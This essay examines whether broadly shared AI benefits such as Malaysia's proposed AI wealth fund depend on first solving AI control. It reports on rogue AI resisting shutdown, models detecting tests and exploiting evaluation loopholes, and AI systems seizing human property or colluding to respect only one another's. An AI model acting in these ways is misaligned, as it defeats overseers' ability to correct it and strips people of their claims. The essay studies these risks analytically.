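# Do Broadly Shared AI Benefits Depend on Solving AI Safety First?

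## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. Several companies are trying to build both. If they succeed, the economic gains could be very large, and many people, including the heads of some of those companies, want the gains to reach everyone. They disagree about how that goal relates to AI safety, the effort to build systems that work reliably and stay under human control. Some argue that safety must come first because nobody can share the gains from systems that people do not control. Others answer that well-controlled AI could still enrich and empower only a few people, or that sharing the gains fairly is part of making AI safe.

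In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund that would share some of the technology's gains with citizens, according to *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (News, 2026). Anwar agreed in principle with a proposal by the US senator Bernie Sanders for a fund that would pay dividends to Americans. His government has not yet explained how it would finance Malaysia's fund, who would qualify or when payments might begin, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*.

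Suppose the study does end in a fund, and a child born in Kuala Lumpur this year expects a dividend in 2056. For the money to arrive, the AI systems have to work well enough to earn it, and people have to still be in control of them. The Malaysian state has to be able to collect the money, and the government in 2056 has to choose to pay it out. Collecting it may be hard. Norway built its wealth fund from petroleum revenues, as the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, notes in a comparison with the Sanders plan. An oil field can't move, but an AI company may be able to book its profits in another country. Engineers can help make the systems work and keep them under control, but they can do almost nothing to make a government pay the dividend.

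### Capability, control and alignment

A capability failure occurs when an AI system cannot do its task reliably, so the expected gains do not arrive or accidents follow. A control failure occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. In the extreme case, humans lose control permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, makes a similar distinction. It lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice as reliability problems, and reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Either failure can occur without the other. An unreliable system may produce few gains but be easy to switch off, while a very capable one could produce large gains even as its operators lose control of it.

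An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) intend. Much of the confusion about "solving AI safety" starts with the separate question of whose intentions should count. In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control. Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and it requires only that some humans could realise those benefits if they chose to. A world in which a totalitarian regime keeps a superintelligence obedient and uses it mostly for bad ends would satisfy both definitions. Carlsmith calls achieving both goals "victory", but Malaysia's citizens could receive none of the benefits from such a victory.

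Writers disagree about where control failure begins. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, and he does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as losses of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is broader in one respect, because it holds that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption by AI even if no AI gains control of anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would require of institutions, describes another route, in which people hand functions of government and the economy to more competent AI systems one at a time until little human influence remains. No AI has gone rogue in that scenario by Carlsmith's definition, but the Malaysian parliament of 2056 might still have no real say over the fund.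 A narrow definition of control failure makes safety easier to achieve but leaves more of what happens to the dividend to politics, while a wide definition counts some of those political questions as safety questions from the start.

### What there is to distribute

Distribution means who receives the income, ownership, access and political power that AI creates. Politicians and companies often promise all of these together, but a policy can provide one without the others.

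Malaysia already bargains for modest benefits. Anwar cited what he described as a $15 billion investment by Google, on terms that include 600 million ringgit ($146 million, about 1% of the total) for water infrastructure in the state of Negeri Sembilan and advanced AI training for 1,000 young Malaysians. Those terms give citizens infrastructure and training but no ownership. The proposed fund would add income. Sanders also wants public ownership. His bill would give the public half of any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, and he expects yearly payments of $1,000 to every American, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, on his Senate office's website, he adds that voting shares and board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. A dividend alone would not provide that political power.

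The difference between income and ownership matters more if AI lowers the labour share, the part of total income that goes to human work (the rest is the capital share). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* warns that as machines create more of the value, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". People who live on wages would then need either a stake in the machines or a transfer from those who have one. Benefit-sharing means transfers, binding or voluntary, that give people or countries that do not own the AI income from it, its services or access to it.

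Access is a separate issue. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, aims to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", as its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles*. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Altman did not offer competing providers as an alternative to concentration. Everyone could have the product while one company remained central and set the terms. Access also depends on things no model developer supplies alone. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for more investment in the infrastructure that runs these systems in different parts of the world, and gives markets, new institutions and redistribution each a role.

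Broadly shared benefits are an outcome in which AI makes nearly everyone much better off, not only its owners and developers. This definition sets a floor but allows a great deal of inequality above it. In principle, it even allows a concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over decisions that others can no longer contest, provided the group is generous. The recipients would then depend on that generosity lasting. Risk researchers often merge concerns about power with concerns about the distribution of benefits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and lists failures of AI systems in another. Separating social harms from machine failures is useful here, but combining power and benefits in one category obscures cases where a country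 spreads income widely while power stays concentrated.

### Four readings of "safety first"

People who say that shared benefits depend on safety may mean any of the following.

1. Safety is a logical precondition. Without human control of advanced AI, there can be no lasting and broad sharing of its gains.
2. Safety comes first in time. Developers and governments should solve it before they build or deploy further, or before they settle who gets what.
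3. Safety has the stronger claim on money and attention. Whatever the order, the next researcher or the next million dollars does more good there than in work on distribution.
4. Safety and sharing depend on each other. The way a society divides the gains changes how safe its AI is, and the safety of its AI changes what there is to divide.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another, though writers easily confuse them. The precondition claim is that sharing requires control, because a loss of control would rule out sharing. It does not follow that control leads to sharing, as Carlsmith's example of a totalitarian regime shows.

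Even if shared benefits depend on control, the rules for sharing them can be written first. The dividend of 2056 depends on control in 2056, but Malaysia can write the law for its fund long before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, and Anwar has said that his government can start engaging with the idea even before there is legislation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, quotes one proponent who wants to set principles now, while nobody knows which country or firm will win, because a winner will have a selfish reason to reject them. Someone can hold that view and still believe that control is strictly necessary. The argument for settling the rules early is stronger if lock-in is likely, meaning that an arrangement of power or ownership becomes very hard to reverse, because waiting would then do more harm.

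A little arithmetic separates the precondition from the claim on money. Write the chance that the dividend arrives as

P = w × c × t × p,

where w is the chance that the systems work, c the chance that people control them if they work, t the chance that the state can collect if both of those hold, and p the chance that those in power then pay. Every factor is a precondition, since a zero anywhere makes the product zero. Take invented values of 0.9 for w and c and 0.5 for t and p. The dividend then has a chance of about 20%. Perfect control would raise that to 22.5%. Raising the state's chance of collecting from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it to about 24%. Exchange the values of c and t, and better control becomes the better buy. So the claim on money turns on how large each gap is and what it costs to narrow it, and the necessity of control settles neither. (The sum also leaves out how bad each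 failure would be. Permanent loss of control could cost far more than a missed dividend, and for many people who put safety first that is the main point.)

Mutual dependence also complicates the formula, because c and p no longer move independently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that because societies tend to spend more on safety as incomes rise, wealth that people gain before AI poses catastrophic risks could make them more cautious afterwards. Sharing can also reduce safety. The AI Safety Book's *Distribution*, a textbook chapter, warns that wide access to powerful AI increases the risk of misuse by the public, while tight control by a small group increases the risk of misuse by officials and elites. Anyone who argues that sharing affects safety therefore also needs to show which kind of sharing does so and whether it helps or harms.

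### Where the two goals came together

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of both goals in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He named two ways the makers of a superintelligence could fail to give it philanthropic aims. They might build it to serve only a select group of people, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in its goals and end up with a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories. He argued that all humans should get a significant share of the benefits, and that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. The exact division might therefore matter less than making sure everyone got something. At this stage, the designers were expected to provide for fair sharing by writing it into the machine's goals.

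Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) moved the duty from the machine to the people who build it. Under what he called the common good principle, they should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely held ethical ideals. The principle appears in a chapter on collaboration, and *Superintelligence 28: Collaboration*, a reading group's notes on that chapter, sets out the reasoning. Several projects that are close to success may fall into a race, in which developers gain by being first and can go faster by spending less on safety. If they collaborate instead, the expected results include more safety, slower progress and more equitable outcomes. Collaboration is thus a common cause of sharing and safety. This comes nearest to mutual dependence, but it is a weaker claim, because two effects of the same cause need not affect each other.

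OpenAI paired safety with broadly shared benefits from its start. According to Fortune's (2026) review of its filings, its stated goal for 2016 and 2017 was to help build safe AI and to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". (OpenAI has since restructured, and a critic quoted by Fortune finds no explicit mention of safety in its current missions.) OpenAI's Charter followed in 2018 (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). In it, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits itself to four principles, the first two being broadly distributed benefits and long-term safety. Under the first, it commits to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Under the second, it makes an unusual pledge to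 stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The Charter does not rank the two principles. The pledge to stand aside for another project depends on that project's values and caution, and includes no explicit test of how widely the project would share the benefits. If the safest rival were also the least willing to share, the Charter would not settle whether OpenAI should stand aside.

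The company's later statements can be read in more than one way. In April 2026 Altman expected periods in which OpenAI and others would have to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further", which is a claim about what must happen first. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world could then help build defences against AI's disruptions. On this view, safety and broad benefits depend on each other. They also wrote that powerful systems must remain subject to human control. These views are consistent, but each needs its own support.

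### What each kind of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument bears most directly on the claim of a logical precondition, because that claim is about what is possible. One coherent case of lasting, broad sharing without human control would refute the claim of strict necessity, leaving it defensible only as a matter of probability. Conceptual argument doesn't estimate how large the gaps are, so a government cannot use it to decide where to spend additional money.

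Formal models are well suited to studying mutual dependence because a modeller can change how much the losers of a race receive and calculate the effect on safety spending. The results may hold only under the model's assumptions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said Bostrom's race model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. The reading group's notes give the example that if precautions brought a developer no benefit, nobody would take any, even without rivals, so a sensible model has to include the winner's own interest in the world's survival.

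Tests and deployment data help us estimate the sizes of w and c, and so assess the claim on money and attention. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a good test result may make a system look better than it is. Figures on who uses AI measure access but provide almost no information about ownership or power.

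When a developer withholds a model on safety grounds, outsiders can see who goes without it and for how long. Such decisions show what people lose when safety has to come before release. It is much harder to observe whether the delay also prevented harm.

Historical evidence is useful mainly for assessing t and p, since companies and governments have many times promised to share the returns from a technology or a resource, and some kept their promises while others did not. It is less useful for assessing the logical precondition, because earlier technologies did not pursue aims of their own against their owners. Current policy programmes can test whether an order in time is necessary. A government that makes real progress on control and on sharing in the same years would be a counterexample. A bill in the US Senate or a study in two Malaysian ministries does not yet amount to such progress.

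## The argument that sharing presupposes human control

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about who will own the world once machines can do all the work. They predicted that unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything will pass to whoever is richest at the time of the change, and then to their heirs. Several critics replied that the essay doesn't address whether people will still be around to levy such a tax, or whether the machines' owners, human or not, will pay it. Trammell and Patel want the gains shared and take human control for granted, so the dispute shows how much of a plan for sharing would still work without that control.

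### Why machines could break the link between capital and wages

Capital here means everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and each hour of work became worth more. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that need no human operators would remove this limit. Owners could keep adding machines, the machines would stay useful, and no shortage of workers would push wages up.

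How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative price changes. Economists often work with a production function in which σ is constant:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a sets the starting shares. If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, then capital income divided by labour income equals

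(a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)^ρ.

If capital's share of income starts at one third, this ratio is 1 to 2. When capital per worker rises a hundredfold and the elasticity is 2, ρ is one half, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of 100, which is 10, and becomes 5 to 1. Capital then takes five sixths of income, or about 83%. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, ρ is −1, so the ratio is divided by 100 and becomes 1 to 200, and capital takes about 0.5%.

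| Elasticity | Output per worker | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 33% |
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times | 83% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | no change | 98% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners hold a hundred times as much capital and earn about 2% of what they used to. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of desert oases who dig so many wells that the price of water collapses. At an elasticity of 2, wages quadruple even though labour's share drops from 67% to 17%. Capital stops raising wages altogether only when robots can replace workers at every task. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms after full automation, but they worry about labour's share because whoever collects the other 83% or 98% also owns the means of production.

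The numbers indicate a direction but are not a forecast. Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that the elasticity has been low so far, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, adds that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Unless machines replace workers perfectly, reaching 100% would require people to keep accumulating capital forever, and they stop when returns fall below what they require, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value in a year, mostly because next year's model makes it obsolete, so the return before depreciation might have to stay above 33% forever.

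The function above has the same problem. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls towards a third of its starting level as capital accumulates. A return that starts at 12% a year would fall towards 4%, and savers would stop accumulating capital long before the hundredfold increase unless AI also made each machine more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that it will, and they think interest rates in a fully automated economy will probably be many times higher than 5%.

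### The taxes and who could collect them

Trammell and Patel mainly propose Piketty's remedy, a high and progressive tax on capital that countries coordinate globally. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so a tax on bequests should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. Taxes on land and other natural resources would also help, since land can't be moved abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits the revenue. Another option is a minimum spending rate, which would stop the wealth of the most persistent savers from outgrowing everyone else's.

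The hard part is coordinating taxes across countries. Suppose an investor with equal capital in two countries starts sending all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, but at a 100% return this would take only a year. A country that attracted capital this quickly might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and other countries could then no longer threaten it with sanctions.

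Albrecht objects that savers can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. Firms would then have less capital and wages would fall, so workers would bear much of the tax for as long as work still pays. This objection is about who ends up paying, and both sides assume that a government can find the capital and make its owners hand over some of it.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other conditions that Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on, most of which he says they leave unstated. Humans have to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make their own decisions, including sensible investment decisions, in a world where AI systems outthink them. There also has to be a working human government whose taxes people pay. He grants that if all this holds, and the law continues to protect private property at any scale, their conclusion follows almost trivially. But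 he objects that a world with such capable machines has more urgent problems than how humans divide the wealth among themselves.

Broad sharing requires only some of the things on this list. People must be alive, but they don't strictly need to own most of the capital if a government can tax whoever does. Malaysia's fund could pay its dividend from taxes on other owners' profits, provided the state can collect them. Ownership and the power to tax are partial substitutes, but a population that had lost both would depend on the goodwill of whoever held the assets.

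Mowshowitz expects people to lose ownership of capital even without theft. He argues that the best returns will go to AI systems instructed to earn them, so if the law lets AI systems own capital, they will end up with nearly all of it. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to take a growing share of income but do not expect the same of AI systems. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher and critic of the essay, imagines a charitable foundation controlled by AI systems. A wealthy philanthropist sets it up to advance science and gives no person a say in it, because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps its intellectual property and reinvests its earnings. Every system does exactly what the founder asked, but none of the income reaches people and nobody can redirect it. People could therefore lose control of capital through a series of their own free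 decisions, even if AI systems remain obedient.

Trammell and Patel do discuss whether people could keep control of the state. Some political economists think democracy spread because industry needed workers, and they fear it will fade when industry no longer needs them. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which may stay widespread because AI could help many people make biological weapons, for instance. They hope for a milder form of this leverage that would still give people a say in the laws. This reply is weak because, as one of their readers pointed out, a pathogen endangers people far more than it endangers a state that runs on machines. Mowshowitz, who sides with Kulveit here, expects the human share of both capital and useful military power to fall to zero, and expects humans to lose control of the state as a result.

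### Property rests on power

Kulveit argues more generally that most economic models take property rights as given. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company maintains. It holds because the state can detect violations, has the force to stop them and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Totalitarian and colonial governments have shown many times that owners keep their property only while those in power let them. Anyone who assumes that property will be stable is therefore also assuming something about who governs, usually without noticing. The Malaysian fund's shares would also be rows in a register, and if AI systems come to run the register, the courts and the police, the value of those shares will depend on what the systems allow.

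Mowshowitz quotes a blunter version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years. Relying on human property law, Yudkowsky wrote, is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The comparison fits a superintelligence that doesn't care about human law, but it gives no reason to expect one. Someone who thinks engineers will succeed at alignment can accept the comparison and still plan a capital tax. Yudkowsky adds that if humans lose control of AI, they also lose their legal claims, however well designed the tax code is.

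The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the scenario for a different reason in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd that such a capable AI would still obey people and the property law of 2025, and it seems more realistic to him that nobody could control it. He also asks why anyone should mind not owning robots if robots can supply everyone with everything. But a person with no wage and no capital can't buy even very cheap food, and Mowshowitz points out that such people would die without some kind of transfer. He adds that in so rich a world, a very small tax could keep everyone alive and very comfortable. Even then, somebody would have to direct the machines to provide for people who have nothing to offer in return.

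### Testing the 0.6% calculation

Kulveit quantifies the danger of hidden assumptions with a hypothetical example. If an analysis ignores ten considerations that could each reverse its result, and the usual view has a 60% chance of being right about each, the analysis holds in 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of possible worlds.

The multiplication is correct only if the ten are independent, and the conditions in this dispute are not. If AI systems stay under human control, it becomes more likely that humans survive, that they keep their property and that governments can tax. Say that control has an even chance, and that each of ten conditions holds with a probability of 90% under control and 30% without it. Each condition still has an overall chance of 60%. But all ten now hold together in about 17% of cases, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure. (The inputs are invented, and other inputs would give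 other answers. With ten conditions at 60% each, the joint probability can lie anywhere between zero and 60%.)

Dependence between the assumptions can also lower the figure. Kulveit warns that some economists combine assumptions that work against each other. Thompson's doubt is an example, because more capable machines may be harder to keep under human law. Two conditions with a 60% chance each will both hold 36% of the time if they are independent, but possibly only 20% of the time if they conflict. So the 0.6% is best read as a warning about long chains of assumptions. Kulveit judges that this essay's central assumptions have about a one in a hundred chance of holding on the default path, and multiplying probabilities cannot confirm that judgement.

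In the invented example, all ten conditions hold together in only about six cases in a million without human control, so nearly all of the 17% comes from worlds where people stay in control. A common cause makes the scenario's probability far higher than Kulveit's product, but it also makes the scenario depend far more heavily on that cause.

None of this rules out conditional analysis. Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, and economists would make little progress if they had to settle every question at once. Even Kulveit thinks a narrow model is sound if its builder clearly marks where it applies. A reader who defended the essay against him agreed that it should carry a disclaimer saying it assumes a very good solution to alignment and the survival of law and markets, but saw no need to list ten assumptions.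 Kulveit replied that when the subject is distribution, "aligned" is too vague unless the writer says to whom, and his example of an AI-run foundation supports his point.

The essay states some of its conditions, such as full automation, but not those about human control. Trammell and Patel also say that Piketty will probably be right about the future, and they advise readers who want a share of it to get into private AI firms. Those are forecasts, so they have to account for the chance that the conditions fail.

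### If people still earn wages

People would need the tax less if they could still earn a living. Thompson expects that they will, because people want things made by other people. He thinks listeners prefer a human podcast host, mistakes included, and that machine-made art will make human art more valuable.

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, takes the idea seriously enough to model it. Let K be the machine-made goods and L the human work that a person consumes, and let the person's satisfaction be

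u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one. But the supply of human work (L) is fixed, while machine-made goods (K) become so plentiful that one more adds almost nothing. If L is 1 and prices are proportional to the satisfaction that the last unit of each provides, human work takes about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild taste for human performers is therefore enough to give labour nearly all the income once machine-made goods are plentiful.

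Trammell still expects labour's share to fall. A concert takes up an evening, so the better machine-made entertainment becomes, the more a concert-goer gives up by attending. Intelligent machines will also keep inventing new goods. He gives the example of Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other firms introduced alternatives. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation now total less than 0.6% of national income. He concludes that the taste for human work will slow the decline but not reverse it.

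A tiny share of income need not mean low pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all work given enough computing power. A worker earns at most what it would cost to replace them with computation. Total output keeps growing and wages don't, so labour's share goes to zero. Total wages are nonetheless at least as high as before AGI. To see why, imagine that 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to produce. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently, the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must already have been earning at least the value of what they would produce in the zone.

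The proof depends on people being able to set up the zone. Restrepo notes that it fails if the AI economy uses up some finite resource that human workers also need. Land and energy are obvious candidates, and whether people could keep enough of both depends on how much control they have. To earn a wage, a singer also needs customers with money and courts that enforce contracts. If labour keeps its value, people depend less on a government's willingness to redistribute, but just as much on control over the systems around them.

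### Benefits without human control

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says people solve the problem if they achieve two goals, safety and access to the benefits of superintelligence, and also build superintelligent agents whose main abilities they can safely use. He calls safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. By his definition, a permanent halt to AI development would not solve the problem, because it would keep people in control of AI but leave them no gains from superintelligence to share.

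Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense would still not be enough for lasting benefits. A company could do so while a careless rival was about to lose control of its own system. For a dividend due in 2056, every actor powerful enough to wreck it would have to keep control of its systems for thirty years. However, Carlsmith points out that people might get much of the benefit from narrower systems, or from fast ones only somewhat better than humans, without superintelligent agents. He also allows for rogue systems that take over only part of civilisation. Some sharing could continue in the rest, so control and sharing are both matters of degree.

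Carlsmith also allows for AI systems that hold power but are neither rogue nor under human control, such as law-abiding AI citizens. If such systems respected human property and paid their taxes, people could enjoy broad and lasting benefits from machines they could not overrule.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason why they might. An AI that owns property has an interest in the legal system that protects that property, and would have something to lose in a rebellion. Even if AIs could easily seize human property, they might not want to, because once seizure becomes normal, every owner has to fear losing their own property. Companies would also have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment, since they would have to persuade their AI systems to hand over part of their wages to cover the costs of training and running them.

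The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar view in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under current law, humans and AI systems are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If AI systems had the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could trade in many small deals, and each would then risk losing future deals if it attacked.

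This argument is weakest in the world that Trammell and Patel describe. Suppose AI systems could seize human assets worth 1,000, and that trade with humans is worth 60 a year to them. Discounted at 5% a year, the trade is worth 1,200, so they gain more by trading than by seizing the assets. If human work becomes nearly worthless and the trade brings in only 6 a year, it is worth 120, and they gain more by seizing the assets. Restrepo's economy moves in this direction, since half the population could stop working there and no one would notice. AI systems might still hold back for fear that their own property would be taken next, but Mowshowitz answers that they could agree to take human property while respecting one another's. Powerful groups have often done this to wealthy groups that lacked power.

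The property-rights reply still shows that human control is not logically necessary for broad benefits. Secure ownership of a tiny fraction of the economy might be enough, since 0.1% of an economy ten thousand times the size of today's is ten times everything people have now. A world in which law-abiding AI systems leave people that much is coherent, whether or not it is likely. But people do need whoever holds power over the machines, including the machines themselves, to keep honouring human claims. If people hold that power, they can enforce their claims themselves; otherwise they have to rely on the AI systems' motives or on incentives that may weaken as people become less useful.

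### Which reading of "safety first" this supports

The argument supports the claim that safety is probably a precondition for broad sharing. If humans lost control of AI, that sharing would probably end, because every method in the dispute, including a capital tax, a share register and a wage contract, needs someone to enforce it. A commenter on *on owning galaxies*, a post about the same scenario, writes that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. This is a reasonable default assumption, though too strong if law-abiding or generous systems are possible. The commenter adds that AI could faithfully follow its company's specification without redistributing anything.

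The argument does not show that safety has to come first in time. It also does not show that the next million dollars should go to safety, since none of these writers compares the cost of making control more likely with the cost of making a global tax more likely.

The claim that safety and sharing depend on each other has some support. Assadi would make people safer by letting AI systems share in property, but that is sharing with machines and might leave people with less. Kulveit's view of the state bears more directly on sharing among people. If people lose their economic power first and their control of government afterwards, how a society divides the early gains affects whether it can still control anything later. Neither Kulveit nor Mowshowitz estimates the size of that effect.

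## Whether a precondition has to be secured first

Even if a loss of control would end broad sharing, it doesn't follow that anyone who wants sharing should work on control first. The LessWrong post *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* examines the same inference for human survival. The future is worth a great deal if people survive this century and almost nothing if they don't, but a project's value still depends on both how much it raises the chance of survival and how much it improves the future that the survivors get.

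### A calculation with three numbers

Let C be the chance that people keep control of advanced AI, and D the chance that they share the benefits broadly if they do. Give a world with both control and broad sharing a value of 1, and a world without control a value of 0. The third number, v, is the value of a world in which people keep control but most of the gains go to a few. The expected value of the future is then

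C × (D + (1 − D)v).

In this invented example, C is 0.8 and D is 0.4. The table shows what raising either chance by ten percentage points would add.

| | v = 0 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the start | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Added by ten points on C | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Added by ten points on D | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If the unequal world is worth nothing, work on sharing does twice as much good as work on control. If it is worth half as much as the shared world, work on control does more good. The two do equal good when v, the value of the unequal world relative to the shared one, equals (C − D)/(1 + C − D), which is about 0.29 here. Work on control gains value as v rises because it makes every kind of controlled world more likely, including the unequal kind. Work on sharing turns unequal worlds into shared ones, which matters less if the unequal ones were already fairly good.

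Two people can therefore agree that control is strictly necessary and agree on both probabilities, yet still disagree about what to do first. "Unequal" covers very different worlds, and v depends on which one they picture. Someone who pictures today's world with richer billionaires might put v at 0.7. Someone who pictures Carlsmith's totalitarian regime might put it at zero, or below zero if permanent tyranny seems worse than losing control to machines.

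The larger problem can also be the one where the next step is worth less. At v = 0.5, raising the chance of control by one point adds more value than raising the chance of sharing by one point. But making sharing certain would add 0.24, while making control certain would add 0.14, because sharing is much further from certain.

Forethought, a research organisation, uses a model similar to this one, with survival in place of control and "flourishing" in place of sharing. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which people have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future they get if they survive is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the best future's value. Achieving the best future whenever people survive would add 72%, or 36 times as much. The ratio is smaller when the two improvements are the same size. In Forethought's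 *Better Futures*, a one-percentage-point increase in flourishing is worth 8 times as much as a one-point increase in survival.

These ratios don't carry over to the sharing of AI's benefits, because they measure success against the best feasible future, which is a very demanding standard. In *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, an essay he no longer endorses, Stein-Perlman (2021) imagines an "Earthly Utopia" in which almost everyone, for ten billion years, lives better than anyone has ever lived. He suspected that wiser people would consider it a catastrophe, because humanity would never use anything outside the solar system. A Malaysian hoping for a dividend in 2056 would consider it a complete success. If success is instead measured against a floor that nearly everyone reaches, D is probably much higher than 10%, and the case for working on it is correspondingly weaker.

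The calculation also leaves out cost. At v = 0, control is still the better investment if a point of it costs less than half as much as a point of sharing. At v = 0.5, sharing is the better investment if a point of it costs less than about 57% as much as a point of control. Nobody knows these costs. A hundred more alignment researchers might find nothing useful, and a campaign for a wealth fund might succeed in Kuala Lumpur without affecting the countries where the AI companies pay their taxes. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers tractability and neglect as well as scale, and finds work on the quality of the future comparable in priority to work on survival, a much more modest result than 36 to 1.

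Finally, the formula treats C and D as independent. At v = 0.5, if a ten-point gain in sharing also raised control by four points, work on sharing and work on control would be equally valuable. Sharing that spread dangerous models widely could instead reduce control. At v = 0, a ten-point gain in sharing would add no value if it lowered control by sixteen points.

### The case for control first

Irreversibility is the usual reason for putting control first. People who control their AI but divide its gains badly can try again later, whereas people who have permanently lost control cannot. Even if the unequal world is worth nothing until a later generation repairs it, its expected value equals the chance of repair, setting aside the harm to those who live before then. With the figures above, a chance greater than 29% puts control first. If the unequal world is worth 0.2 even without repair,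 a chance of about 11% is enough. The argument therefore requires unequal arrangements to be easier to undo than a loss of control, but not necessarily easy.

A second argument is that sharing will require less sacrifice as AI makes the world richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect that progress to more than double average incomes, and abundant robot labour could raise them far more. With gains that large, they suggest, decision-makers who understood what was coming might care much more about managing the transition well than about getting a slightly bigger share for themselves.

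Abundance does make a fixed minimum affordable with the very small tax that Mowshowitz had in mind. If output grows a hundredfold, a payment that would take 10% of it today takes 0.1%. But people who must give up a fifth of their wealth give up the same share however rich they become, and political power, such as seats on a board, doesn't grow with output. Abundance is therefore a better reason to postpone the dividend than to postpone the voting shares that Sanders wants for the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that the new wealth could end up in a few hands.

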